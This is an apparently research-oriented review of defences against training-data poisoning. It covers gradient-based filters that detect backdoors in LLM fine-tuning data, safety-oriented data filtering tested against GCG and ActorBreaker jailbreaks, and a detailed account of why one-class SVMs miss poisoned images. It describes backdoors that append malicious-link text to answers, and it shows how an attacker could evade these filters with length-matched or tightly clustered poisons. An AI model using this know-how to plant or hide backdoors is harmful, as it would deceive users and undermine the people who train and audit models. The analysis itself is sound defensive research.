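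Part of the problem was the threshold. For one matrix in the middle of the network, the best possible threshold would have given an F1 of 95.37%, but the one chosen automatically gave 18.18%. The scores there separated clean from poisoned samples, but the filter put the threshold in the wrong place. In the first block, even the best threshold gave an F1 below 55% for most matrices.

### Is it detecting poison or long answers?

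According to *GradSentry*, a poisoned sample has a spread-out gradient because it has to both preserve the model's normal behaviour and link the trigger to the attacker's output. A simpler possible explanation is that the poisoned answers are longer than the clean ones. Every attack in these tests leaves the correct answer in place and appends the same phrase, which tells the user to click a malicious link for more information.

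Length affects the score directly. Each token contributes one term $(p_t - y_t)h_t^\top$ to the gradient, and each term has a single non-zero singular value. A sum of $T$ such terms has at most $T$. The entropy is highest when these are all equal, so for an answer of up to 16 tokens

$$\bar H \le \frac{\log T}{\log 16}$$

This assumes that the loss counts only the tokens of the answer, which is common in fine-tuning but which the paper does not specify.

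| Tokens in the answer | Highest possible score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.58 |
| 7 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 0.90 |
| 16 | 1 |

Wu and colleagues report that clean answers in these datasets average about five tokens. An answer of that length cannot score above 0.58, whatever its content. The attacker's phrase adds at least seven tokens, which raises the maximum score to 0.90 or more. On FreebaseQA, CoQA and NQ, the best thresholds were between 0.749 and 0.759, almost exactly the maximum score for an eight-token answer. This is what one would expect if the score mostly measured length, though it could be a coincidence.

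The trouble on WebQA fits this explanation too. Wu and colleagues' training prompt for WebQA asks for a list of all relevant answers, and some questions, such as which countries border Slovakia, have several. Clean samples with long lists could score as high as poisoned ones. The FreebaseQA prompt also asks for a list, but trivia questions usually have only one answer.

How GradSentry shrinks the gradient could add to the effect. GraCeFul shrinks its matrix after the cosine transform, but GradSentry takes the first eighth of the rows directly. Those rows cover only the first 4,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary, which are mostly common word pieces. They are likely to include the ordinary words in the attacker's phrase, but they leave out many of the names in clean answers.

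This argument would fail if the loss also counted the prompt, because even the shorter prompts have dozens of tokens and every sample could reach a score of 1. In the paper's test of an informed attacker, who put extra sentences in front of the question, GradSentry's recall and F1 barely changed, which gives some reason to think the loss doesn't count the prompt.

An easy, direct test would be to append a harmless phrase of the same length to some clean answers and see whether GradSentry flags them. Another would be to compare GradSentry with a filter that only counts tokens. *GradSentry* reports neither control. Without one, the results are good evidence that the filter finds answers with this phrase attached, but weak evidence that high entropy is a mark of backdoors in general.

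The informed attacker also kept only the first 50% or 70% of the correct answer. GradSentry still caught every poisoned sample, but those samples contained the full malicious phrase. The paper leaves open whether an attacker could succeed by choosing text that directly minimises the score, and notes that this would be hard to compute. If length drives the score, the attacker may not need to compute anything, because a backdoor that swaps one short answer for another would leave the poisoned samples no longer than the clean ones. A sample with a one-token answer always scores close to 0.

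GraCeFul doesn't depend on length in the same way, but it may depend on repeated wording. Every poisoned answer ends with the same words, so the gradients of these answers have a large part in common and should form a tight group. But a defender wouldn't need gradients to notice that a tenth of the answers in a dataset end with the same link. Neither filter has been tested on an attack in which the malicious answers vary in wording and match the clean ones in length, which would be a much better test of whether gradients add anything to simpler checks.

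### Harm without a trigger

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* that fine-tuning on harmless samples with high self-influence can weaken a model's safety training. A sample with an outlying gradient may therefore be worth removing even if the gradient is not evidence of an attack.

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) look for training data that makes a model less safe, whether or not anyone put it there on purpose. They note that GraCeFul and GradSentry target backdoors with a trigger and a fixed response, and that this kind of harm has neither. They search for samples whose gradients resemble those of known unsafe answers, rather than for outliers.

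Their method, SimpleLoRIF, stores far less per sample than GraCeFul. The gradient of any weight matrix in the network is a sum of products of two vectors, as it is for the output layer. SimpleLoRIF multiplies both vectors by fixed random matrices that shorten them to 32 numbers each, so it never has to build the full gradient. Random projections of this kind preserve the similarity between gradients on average. The result is a 32 × 32 matrix, which the method approximates by its largest single pattern, $uv^\top$. It then stores just the 64 numbers in $u$ and $v$. The similarity between samples $a$ and $b$ is

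$$s(a, b) = \sum_{\text{layers}} (u_a \cdot u_b)(v_a \cdot v_b)$$

To save time, Reddy and colleagues use only the last four transformer blocks. They also omit the Hessian correction from the method they built on, arguing that they need only to rank the samples. But the correction can change the ranking too, so whether omitting it is justified depends on the results.

SafeTulu is a filtered version of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning set with 939,343 examples. The gradient filter compared every Tulu 3 example with 43,469 unsafe answers from the SafeRLHF dataset and removed the 20% that were most similar. Computing all the gradients with a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, took about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors.

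The safety test used GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of characters that gets the model to comply with a harmful request when added to it. The four baselines were training on everything, removing 20% at random, removing the 20% that a larger language model rated least safe, and applying a 2024 gradient filter by Luxi He and colleagues. The table shows how often the attack succeeded, averaged over three training runs.

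| Model | All data | Random removal | Language-model judge | He's filter | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu ranked first with every model. It also did best against ActorBreaker, an attack that approaches the harmful request gradually over several turns. Its gains over training on all the data were smaller there, at three to seven percentage points. Scores on general knowledge, coding and mathematics mostly stayed close to those of the models trained on all the data.

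The comparison with the judge somewhat favors SafeTulu. When Reddy and colleagues varied the share of data removed for Llama 3.2 1B, the gradient filter worked best at 20%, with an attack success rate of 30.3%, and the judge worked best at 10%, with a rate of 35.0%. Comparing each method at its best setting narrows the gap from about nine percentage points to five. Removing too much data hurt both methods, and at 40% the gradient filter did no better than no filtering.

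The filter's detection rate can't be measured, because nobody knows which examples in Tulu 3 make a model less safe. It removed about 40% of two subsets built from harmful or adversarial prompts, including at least some plain refusals. A refusal of a harmful request may have a similar gradient to an unsafe answer because both concern the same subject. Reddy and colleagues also found that the filter tended to remove simple coding tasks, arithmetic word problems and failed attempts to run code, but they caution that these patterns don't establish a cause.

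In a separate experiment, the bad examples were known. Earlier research found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it behave badly in conversations unrelated to programming. Reddy and colleagues took 6,000 insecure code samples and 6,000 matching secure ones, and scored each by its similarity to harmful answers that such a model had given. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a random insecure sample scores higher than a random secure one (0.5 for guessing).

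The AUC was 0.865 for a Mistral model and 0.604 for a Qwen model. Before the models were fine-tuned on the insecure code, it was 0.431 and 0.552, so the gradients were of little or no use for detecting that code until the models had already been trained on it. This would make the method more useful for tracing the cause of a problem than for preventing one. The signal also doesn't always transfer between models. When the Qwen model scored the samples against the Mistral model's harmful answers, the AUC fell to 0.247, which means the secure code usually ranked as more suspicious than the insecure code.

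## How a one-class SVM decides what is an outlier

A one-class SVM works on any set of points, whatever their coordinates represent, whereas most of the detectors so far were designed specifically for poisoned data. *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection* (Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues, 2000) introduced it, and *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (2001) gave the full version. The method finds a small region that contains most of the data, and the user chooses roughly what share to leave outside. Schölkopf and colleagues argued that this is easier than estimating the data's density everywhere.

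### Separating the data from the origin

An ordinary SVM separates two labelled classes with a hyperplane, the equivalent of a straight line in higher dimensions, and leaves the widest margin between them. A one-class SVM has no second class, so it separates the data from the origin instead.

In the original coordinates this would often make little sense, since the origin might lie in the middle of the data. The method therefore first maps each point $x$ to a point $\Phi(x)$ in another space. It never computes $\Phi$ directly. It needs only the dot products between mapped points, which a kernel function supplies. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

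$$k(x, x') = \Phi(x)\cdot\Phi(x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x - x'\|^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

The kernel is 1 when two points are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate set by the width $s$. Every mapped point is at distance 1 from the origin because $k(x,x) = 1$, and the angle between any two is less than 90° because $k$ is always positive. A hyperplane can therefore always separate the mapped data from the origin.

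To find the best hyperplane for $n$ points, the method solves

$$\min_{w,\,\xi,\,\rho}\; \frac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i - \rho \qquad \text{subject to} \quad w\cdot\Phi(x_i) \ge \rho - \xi_i, \quad \xi_i \ge 0$$

The hyperplane is the set of points where $w\cdot\Phi(x) = \rho$, and its distance from the origin is $\rho/\|w\|$. Decreasing $\|w\|$ or increasing the offset $\rho$ moves the hyperplane away from the origin, which shrinks the region that counts as normal. The slack variable $\xi_i$ measures how far point $i$ falls short of the hyperplane, and $\nu$, between 0 and 1, determines how heavily the method penalises the shortfall.

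In practice, software solves an equivalent problem, the dual, which has one weight $\alpha_i$ for each point. Setting the derivatives of the Lagrangian to zero gives $w = \sum_i \alpha_i\Phi(x_i)$, and substituting this leaves

$$\min_{\alpha}\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\,k(x_i,x_j) \qquad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le \alpha_i \le \frac{1}{\nu n}, \quad \sum_i\alpha_i = 1$$

The minimised sum is a weighted average of the similarity between points, so the solution puts most of the weight on points unlike the others. Points with positive weight are the support vectors. A point outside the boundary always has the maximum weight, $1/(\nu n)$. A point with weight strictly between zero and the maximum is exactly on the boundary, so the method uses such points to find $\rho$.

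A point $x$ is an outlier if the decision function is negative:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,k(x_i, x) - \rho$$

### A weighted density estimate

With a Gaussian kernel, the sum in the decision function places a weighted bump on each support vector and adds up the heights of the bumps at $x$. A point counts as normal if the support vectors near it have enough total weight. If $\nu = 1$, the constraints force every weight to be $1/n$, and the sum is, up to a constant, a Parzen window estimate, a standard way of estimating density from samples. At lower values of $\nu$, many weights are usually zero, and the sum may be a poor guide to the density of the data near $x$.

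The reference page for scikit-learn's *OneClassSVM* has an example with five points on a line, using $\nu = 0.5$ and a width of about 0.71, so the maximum weight is $1/(0.5 \times 5) = 0.4$. The scores in the table are the page's scores, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1.

| Point | Weight | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.712 | Outlier |
| 0.44 | 0.2 | 0.822 | On the boundary |
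| 0.45 | 0 | 0.822 | Normal |
| 0.46 | 0 | 0.822 | Normal |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.693 | Outlier |

The two outliers together have 80% of the weight. They contribute about three-quarters of the score of the normal point at 0.46. Each outlier also contributes more than half of its own score, because it is in the training data and $k(x,x) = 1$. A suspicious point therefore raises its own score and looks more normal, although the effect of any one point shrinks as $\nu n$ grows.

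### What ν controls

Schölkopf and colleagues proved that, as long as $\rho$ is not zero, $\nu$ is an upper bound on the share of training points that are outliers and a lower bound on the share that are support vectors. Both bounds follow from the constraints on the weights. Every outlier has weight $1/(\nu n)$ and the weights add up to 1, so there can be at most $\nu n$ outliers. No support vector can have more than that weight, so there must be at least $\nu n$ of them. In the five-point example $\nu n$ is 2.5, and there are two outliers and three support vectors.

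With 5,000 points and $\nu = 0.01$, $\nu n$ is 50, so the maximum weight is 0.02 and the SVM can flag at most 50 points.

With 50 points and the same $\nu$, $\nu n$ is 0.5 and the maximum weight is 2. The weights add up to 1, so no point can reach that maximum, and the SVM cannot flag any point, however unusual it is. The user would have to raise $\nu$ above 0.02 before the SVM could flag even one outlier. Some poisoning research uses datasets this small. In one of their tests, Peri and colleagues filtered 500 images from the ten classes of CIFAR-10, or about 50 per class if the classes were equal in size.

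As the dataset grows, the share of outliers and the share of support vectors both approach $\nu$, provided the points are independent draws from a continuous distribution and the kernel is smooth, as the Gaussian is. This holds whether or not the data contain anything suspicious, so on 5,000 clean images with $\nu = 0.01$, a defender should expect to lose close to 50 of them.

### Kernel width

Suppose two points are one unit apart. With a width of 0.1, the kernel value between them is about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, so the SVM treats them as completely dissimilar. With a width of 100, the value is 0.99995, so the SVM treats them as almost the same point.

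As the kernel width approaches zero, every point is similar only to itself. *The Mean and Median Criterion for Automatic Kernel Bandwidth Selection* (Chaudhuri, Kakde and colleagues, 2017) describes this as severe overfitting, because every training point becomes a support vector. A new point is similar to none of them and scores close to zero, so the SVM almost always rejects it. But the SVM rejects none of the training points, so a defender can't use it to filter the training set. For any $\nu$ below 1, every weight is $1/n$ and every training point scores $1/n$, which puts them all exactly on the boundary.

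If the width is very large, the kernel is approximately $1 - \|x - x'\|^2/(2s^2)$. Substituting this into the decision function gives

$$\sum_i\alpha_i\,k(x_i,x) \approx \text{constant} - \frac{\|x - a\|^2}{2s^2}, \qquad a = \sum_i\alpha_i x_i$$

The score now depends only on the distance from a single centre $a$, so the boundary is a sphere. In *Peak Criterion for Kernel Bandwidth Selection for Support Vector Data Description*, Kakde, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2016) observed the same change in reverse, with the boundary going from spherical to wiggly as they lowered the width. They used a closely related method that encloses the data in the smallest possible sphere and is equivalent to the one-class SVM when the kernel is Gaussian. A spherical boundary can enclose a lot of empty space, so if a class forms two separate clusters, a poisoned sample in the gap between them would count as normal.

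Schölkopf and colleagues showed the effect of both settings on a two-dimensional dataset with a few stray points in one corner. Their width parameter $c$ corresponds to $2s^2$.

| ν | Width parameter $c$ | Support vectors | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 59% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 24% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 65% | 38% |

With the settings in the first row, the stray points had almost no influence on the boundary. Lowering $\nu$ or reducing the width made the SVM fit its boundary to them as if they were meaningful data. The effect of $\nu$ is a problem for a defender, because a low value is the natural choice when poison is rare.

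### Choosing the settings without labels

A defender with some labelled poison could try many combinations of $\nu$ and $s$ and keep the one that caught the most poison for an acceptable number of false alarms. Without labels, the defender only gets a different list of flagged samples from each combination. The length of a list doesn't help the defender choose, because it depends mostly on $\nu$. Setting $\nu$ well requires an estimate of the poison rate, and even a perfect estimate doesn't ensure that the flagged samples are the poisoned ones.

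There are several rules for choosing the width from unlabelled data, but they can disagree badly. By default, scikit-learn sets $1/(2s^2)$ to one divided by the number of features times the variance of the data. If the features have similar means, this makes $s$ about half the typical distance $D$ between two points (the root mean square). Chaudhuri and colleagues propose

$$s = \frac{D}{\sqrt{\ln\big((n-1)/\delta^2\big)}}$$

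with $\delta = \sqrt{2}\times 10^{-6}$. For 5,000 points, this is about $0.17D$. The two widths differ only by a factor of three, but the kernel between two points at distance $D$ is about 0.14 under the first rule and $2 \times 10^{-8}$ under the second. Under the first rule a typical pair of points has some influence on each other's scores, and under the second it has practically none.

Chaudhuri and colleagues tested their rule partly on two-dimensional data, where they could check the boundary by eye. On a dataset with four clusters, the rule merged two nearby clusters, while Kakde and colleagues' slower method kept all four separate. Nobody can check the boundary this way in a feature space with hundreds of dimensions. Chaudhuri and colleagues call choosing the width without labels "an extremely difficult problem" and accept that their rule may fail on some kinds of data.

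Another approach is to generate artificial outliers just beyond the edge of the data and choose the width that best separates them from the real points. *The Trace Criterion for Kernel Bandwidth Selection for Support Vector Data Description* (Chaudhuri, Sadek and colleagues, 2018) describes methods of this kind. The artificial outliers make ordinary cross-validation possible, but a width that suits them may not suit poison, especially if the attacker made the poison resemble clean data.

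### Cost

A one-class SVM uses its kernel to compare every pair of points, so the number of kernel values grows with the square of the number of samples. A dataset of 5,000 samples has 25 million values, and one of 50,000 has 2.5 billion, which would take up 20 GB at eight bytes each. Software can avoid storing them all by recomputing some as needed, but this takes longer. According to an early version of the scikit-learn documentation, the running time grows with the number of features times between the square and the cube of the number of samples.

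Fitting one model per class reduces the computation. Ten models of 5,000 samples need a tenth as many kernel values as one model of 50,000, and if the running time grows with the cube of the number of samples, they take a hundredth of the time. scikit-learn also offers a linear version whose running time grows in proportion to the number of samples. Combined with an approximation of the kernel, it gives boundaries similar to those of the kernel version.

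### Applying it to poisoned data

Peri and colleagues looked for poisoned images by fitting a separate one-class SVM to the penultimate-layer activations of each class's training images, with a Gaussian kernel and $\nu = 0.01$. They treated any image outside its own class's boundary as an outlier and removed it before training.

Fitting a separate model to each class saves time and can also make poisoned samples easier to detect. In a model of the whole dataset, a *Poison Frogs* image labelled "dog" would sit among the real fish and look normal, but in a model of the dog class it might stand out. To look for bad examples in a set of handwritten digits, Schölkopf and colleagues instead fitted one model to all the digits and added ten entries to each image to represent its label. Without those entries, the SVM could not have found mislabelled digits. Most of the 20 most extreme outliers were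 atypical or mislabelled, but the experiment gives no detection rate because they did not count the bad digits that the SVM missed.

In principle, a defender could fit the same model to per-sample gradients. The kernel needs only the distances between gradients, and for the last layer these are cheap to compute. If $e = p - y$ is the prediction error and $h$ the penultimate-layer activations, then

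$$g_a\cdot g_b = (e_a\cdot e_b)(h_a\cdot h_b), \qquad \|g_a - g_b\|^2 = \|g_a\|^2 + \|g_b\|^2 - 2\,g_a\cdot g_b$$

so the defender never has to build the full gradients. But the samples that a trained model fits well, including any memorised poison, would form a dense group near zero, so the SVM would probably treat them as normal and flag mainly long gradients.

### Fitting on contaminated data

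It is not entirely clear whether the one-class SVM was meant for data that already contain outliers. The title of the original paper refers to novelty detection, in which the training data are clean. But Schölkopf and colleagues added the slack variables specifically to allow for outliers, and their test on handwritten digits searched the same data they had fitted the model to. They also proved that moving an outlier slightly in the direction of $w$ does not change the hyperplane. This result does not directly imply protection against extreme poison when the kernel is Gaussian. Every mapped point then has length 1, and a small move in that direction would change its length, so no small change to the input can produce such a move.

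scikit-learn's advice is less favourable. Its user guide describes the one-class SVM as sensitive to outliers and therefore not very good at outlier detection, though it may still work if the user tunes $\nu$ carefully. scikit-learn's *Comparing anomaly detection algorithms for outlier detection on toy datasets* recommends it mainly for novelty detection with an uncontaminated training set. The example adds 15% random noise to small two-dimensional datasets and sets $\nu$ to 0.15, an advantage that a defender who doesn't know the poison rate lacks. The software's default for $\nu$ is 0.5, so a defender who left it unchanged would lose almost half of a large clean class.

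## Why one-class SVMs miss poisoned samples

Peri and colleagues tested a one-class SVM against two clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10, and it missed almost four-fifths of the poisoned images in each. The SVM was a baseline for their method, Deep k-NN. Deep k-NN finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of each training image in feature space and removes the image unless its label is the most common one among them. A *Poison Frogs* image labelled "dog" sits among fish in feature space, so most of its neighbours are labelled "fish" and Deep k-NN removes it. Another baseline, the L2-norm filter, removes a fixed share of each class, starting with the images farthest from the class average. A random filter served as a control.

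The feature-collision test used the *Poison Frogs* attack, with 16 sets of 50 poisoned images, and seems to have covered the full training set of 5,000 images per class. The convex-polytope test used 102 sets of five poisoned images, each set surrounding the target image in feature space. In this test the filters searched only 500 images, about 50 per class. In both tests the networks had learned their features from clean images.

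| Attack | Filter | Poisons removed | Clean images removed | Attacks stopped | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Deep k-NN | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 100% | 74.6% |
| Feature collision | L2 norm | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 50% | 74.6% |
| Feature collision | One-class SVM | 168 of 800 | 1.0% | 37.5% | 74.5% |
| Feature collision | Random | 84 of 800 | 10.0% | 12.5% | 74.5% |
| Convex polytope | Deep k-NN | 510 of 510 | 4.3% | 100% | 93.9% |
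| Convex polytope | L2 norm | 509 of 510 | 9.1% | 99.0% | 93.4% |
| Convex polytope | One-class SVM | 114 of 510 | 7.1% | 29.9% | 91.7% |
| Convex polytope | Random | 47 of 510 | 10.0% | 33.2% | 91.3% |

The SVM detected 21% of the poisoned images in the feature-collision test and 22% in the polytope test. This is better than chance, since it removed poisoned images at 21 times the rate of clean ones in the first test and three times the rate in the second. In the polytope test, it caught more than twice as many poisoned images as random removal did but stopped slightly fewer attacks, though that last difference is small enough to be noise.

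According to the paper's text, the random filter removed 1% of the data in the feature-collision test, but the table gives 10%. The filter caught 84 poisons, or 10.5% of the total, so the table is probably right.

A more important oddity is that the SVM removed 7.1% of the clean images in the polytope test. With $\nu = 0.01$, it should leave at most 1% of the training points outside its boundary, and none in a class of 50. Peri and colleagues don't explain this, but rounding error could be the cause. When $\nu n$ is below 1, every support vector lies exactly on the boundary, and a tiny numerical error could put some of them on the wrong side. If that happened, the SVM's choices in this test were partly arbitrary, and the result is weak evidence about what a well-tuned SVM would do.

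Deep k-NN's earlier scores were near-perfect, but it did much worse when Han and colleagues retested it on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons per dataset. It found between 19 and 219 of them on average, depending on the attack, and 46–91% of the images it removed were clean. Against feature collision it found at most 115. Peri and colleagues had kept only successful attacks, whose poisons probably lay close to the target. In Han and colleagues' undefended trials, feature collision succeeded only 15–35% of the time. Poisons that don't reach the target's neighbourhood keep neighbours of their own class, which makes them hard for Deep k-NN to detect. Even so, no attack succeeded more than 20% of the time after Deep k-NN had filtered the data.

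### The limit on flagged images

In the polytope test, the five poisons made up about 10% of their class, but $\nu = 0.01$ allows only 1% to fall outside the boundary, so the SVM could not have caught all five even if it had ranked every image perfectly.

The limit doesn't explain the feature-collision result. It is about 50 images in a class of 5,000, and each set had 50 poisons, so a perfect ranking would have caught all of them. The L2-norm filter could also remove about 50 images from that class, but it chose them considerably better, catching 25 poisons per set on average while the SVM caught ten.

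The L2-norm filter did even better in the polytope test, catching 509 of 510 poisons while removing 9.1% of the clean images. That percentage is consistent with removing a tenth of each class, or five images. The five images farthest from the average of the poisoned class must therefore almost always have been the five poisons, so the features contained enough information to find them without using other classes' labels.

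### A boundary fitted to the poison

Both the SVM and the L2-norm filter learn what is normal from poisoned data, but the SVM can be far more sensitive to the poison. Suppose a class has 45 clean images with positions between −1 and 1 on a line, averaging 0, and five poisoned images at 10. The average of all 50 is 1. The poisoned images are 9 away from that average and the clean images are at most 2 away, so the L2-norm filter removes the poisoned images first.

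A one-class SVM with a very wide kernel and a $\nu$ too low to exclude any point fits the smallest interval that contains all 50 points. This interval runs from −1 to 10, with its centre at 4.5. The poisons are 5.5 from the centre, as far as a clean image at −1, and the SVM treats both as normal. Unlike the average, which every image influences, the SVM's boundary depends only on the support vectors, and the most extreme points are the most likely to become support vectors.

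How much this contributed to Peri and colleagues' results is unknown, because they didn't fit a second SVM to clean images for comparison. Zhang, Cushing and Grosso (2022), in *Defending OC-SVM based IDS from poisoning attacks*, measured the damage in intrusion detection, where a one-class SVM learns a computer's normal behaviour and flags departures from it. They trained SVMs on records of system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, then added records of real attacks to the training data. When they chose the records farthest outside the original boundary, accuracy fell as low as 50%, with fewer than one malicious record for every ten normal ones. Half of the test records were malicious, so this is no better than guessing. Records close to the boundary did noticeable harm only in larger numbers.

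### Poisons that make their own region look dense

With a Gaussian kernel, a suspicious point raises its own normality score, and poisons that lie close together also raise each other's scores. The dual problem shows how few poisons are needed for all of them to pass as normal.

Suppose $m$ poisoned images are so alike that the kernel treats them as one point, and so far from the clean images that their similarity to them is practically zero. Let $A$ be the total weight on the poisons and $\kappa$ the weighted average similarity among the clean support vectors, including each one's similarity to itself. If $\kappa$ stays roughly constant, the SVM minimises

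$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(A^2 + \kappa(1-A)^2\Big), \qquad \text{which is smallest at} \quad A = \frac{\kappa}{1+\kappa}$$

The poisons end up outside the boundary only if the limit of $1/(\nu n)$ on each point's weight stops them from reaching this total. That requires

$$m < \nu n\,\frac{\kappa}{1+\kappa}$$

Since $\kappa$ cannot exceed 1, the SVM can flag such a group only if it has fewer than $\nu n/2$ members. In a class of 5,000 with $\nu = 0.01$, a group of 25 identical poisons always passes as normal, however far it is from the other points. Under scikit-learn's default kernel width, a typical pair of points has a similarity of 0.14. If $\kappa$ has that value, a group of seven also passes.

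Raising $\nu$ helps, but it also makes the SVM reject more clean images. With $\kappa = 0.14$, the SVM could flag a group of 50 poisoned images only if $\nu$ were above about 0.08. It would then reject around 400 images from the class, about 350 of them clean.

The *Poison Frogs* attack makes every poison imitate the same target, so its poisons should form roughly this kind of group. They can't have been identical in Peri and colleagues' test, or the SVM would have caught none of them. But a weaker form of the effect might explain why the L2-norm filter caught more than twice as many as the SVM. Other poisons affect a sample's distance from the class average only by shifting that average.

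Deep k-NN has a similar weakness when $k$ is small, because a tight group of poisons can then win the vote. Setting $k$ above twice the number of poisons prevents them from forming a majority. The defender doesn't know that number, so Peri and colleagues recommend a $k$ of one to two times the size of a class. In their experiments this caught every polytope poison, while much larger values removed too many clean images. Detection suffered when the target image's own class was underrepresented, because too few of its images were nearby to outvote the poisons. It improved after Peri and colleagues duplicated images from that class to balance the data.

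### The labels of neighbouring images

A one-class SVM fitted to the images labelled "dog" uses no fish images. If a poisoned dog image lies among the fish images, the SVM can measure only how unusual it is for a dog, and some genuine dog images are unusual too. Deep k-NN can tell the two apart because an unusual genuine dog may still have mostly dogs for neighbours.

The feature-collision results fit this explanation. Deep k-NN and the L2-norm filter used the same features, but deep k-NN found twice as many poisons and removed fewer clean images. The polytope results fit less well, because the L2-norm filter found nearly every poison without using other classes' labels. The lack of neighbours' labels may therefore have hurt the SVM in the feature-collision test, but it can't explain why the SVM missed the polytope poisons.

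Neighbours' labels are also only as useful as the feature space. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied an attack that plants a backdoor by changing 3% of CIFAR-10's labels and none of its images. They scored each image by the share of its 20 nearest neighbours that had a different label, and used the same score in three feature spaces. For a backdoor that makes the model classify dogs as cats, these were the results:

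| Source of the features | AUC |
|---|---|
| Network trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public image network that never saw the labels | 0.967 |
| Same network as in the first row, trained on correct labels | 0.995 |

A network that has learned the wrong labels moves mislabelled images towards the class they are labelled as, so their neighbours in feature space have the same label. This doesn't explain why the SVM failed in Peri and colleagues' tests, because their networks learned from clean images. But a defender who has to train on the suspect data would face this problem, and it would probably affect an SVM too.

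### Distances in high dimensions

A common argument against distance-based outlier detection is that distances become nearly equal when there are many dimensions. Take two points whose $d$ coordinates are independent and follow a standard Gaussian distribution. Their difference in each coordinate has variance 2, so the squared distance between them has a mean of $2d$ and a standard deviation of $2\sqrt{2d}$. The relative variation is

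$$\frac{2\sqrt{2d}}{2d} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{d}}$$

If the features were independent Gaussians with equal variance, the standard deviation of the squared distance between two points would be 100% of its mean in two dimensions but only about 6% in 512, the size of ResNet-18's penultimate layer. Under scikit-learn's default kernel width, most pairs of points in 512 dimensions would then have a similarity between 0.12 and 0.15, which gives the SVM little basis for separating poisoned samples from clean ones.

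But the features of a trained network are far from independent, and Peri and colleagues' results suggest that distances were still informative. The L2-norm filter and Deep k-NN both rely on Euclidean distance, and both found almost all the polytope poisons using the same features on which the SVM failed.

High dimension can make poison easier to detect. In 512 independent dimensions, a clean point's squared distance from the centre is about 512, with a standard deviation of 32. A poison shifted by half a standard deviation in every coordinate has an expected squared distance of 640, which is four standard deviations above the clean average, even though the shift would not stand out in any single coordinate. A poison that differs in only a few coordinates is harder to detect, because random variation in the others hides the difference.

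There is some evidence that high dimension hurts density estimates more than it hurts simple distances. In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) compared several outlier detectors on a spam dataset with 54 features and on MNIST digits with 784. Local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, was the best detector on the spam data and the worst on MNIST. Paudice et al. attribute this to the difficulty of estimating density in high dimensions. A one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel is also a kind of density estimate, so it may well have the same difficulty, but the one-class SVM they tested used no kernel, so their results don't test this.

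### Does the same hold for gradients?

Nobody appears to have published a test of how many poisons a one-class SVM catches when it is fitted to the per-sample gradients of a poisoned training set. The claim that it would fail there too is an inference from results in feature space, and some causes of those failures are more likely than others to apply to gradients.

The limit set by $\nu$ and the effect of fitting the boundary to poison apply to gradients as they do to any set of points. The objection about labels is weaker for gradients, because last-layer gradients depend on the label. Until the network memorises the poison, an image labelled "dog" that it classifies as a fish will have a different gradient from most dogs. An SVM could detect this difference without using any fish images.

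Dimension is harder to judge because the gradient's entries are far from independent. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 512 activations and ten prediction errors determine all 5,120 entries of the last-layer gradient. The formula above would give a relative variation of only 2% if those entries were independent.

Whether poisons form a dense group in gradient space probably depends on the attack. In federated learning, many clients train copies of a model on their own data and send only their updates to a server. *STAR-FL* (2026) reports that when malicious clients try to plant a backdoor, their last-layer updates resemble each other more than honest clients' updates do. Each update combines the gradients of many samples, so this is only indirect evidence, but it suggests that backdoor poisons could form a group dense enough for a one-class SVM to treat as normal. A one-class SVM would detect the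 isolated clean-label poisons that EPIC removes much more easily.

Outlier detection on gradients has worked in split learning, where a client runs the first layers of a network on its own data and a server runs the rest and sends gradients back. A malicious server can send gradients that train the client's layers for another purpose. In *SplitOut* (Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues, 2023), the client briefly trains the whole network on about 1% of its data to get examples of honest gradients, then uses local outlier factor to compare the server's gradients with them. This detected the known attacks with almost no false alarms. But the detector had honest gradients to learn from, which a one-class SVM fitted to a poisoned training set does not. A server that replaces the entire training objective may also be much easier to detect than a few poisoned samples, so it is unclear whether the SVM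 would do as well.

### When a one-class SVM works

One-class SVMs do better when they can learn from clean data. Paudice and colleagues fitted one to trusted examples of each class and removed new training examples that scored worse than 99% of the trusted ones. With this threshold, $\nu$ doesn't limit how many poisons the SVM can flag. The poisons were designed to damage a linear classifier as much as possible. The table gives the classifier's test error when the attacker added poison equal to 20% of the training set.

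| Dataset | Trusted examples | No poison | Poison, no filter | One-class SVM | Distance to fifth-nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 200 | 11.2% | 19.5% | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| MNIST, 1s and 7s | 800 | 3.7% | 39.1% | 7.8% | 7.0% |

The one-class SVM undid about 70% of the damage on the spam data and 88% on MNIST, but it still did worse than measuring the distance to the fifth-nearest trusted example. The attacks were easy to detect because they did not constrain the poison to stay close to the clean data. Examples with flipped labels did less damage but were harder to filter out, even with one of the better detectors. Paudice and colleagues warn that if the reference data aren't clean, an attacker can poison the outlier detector itself.

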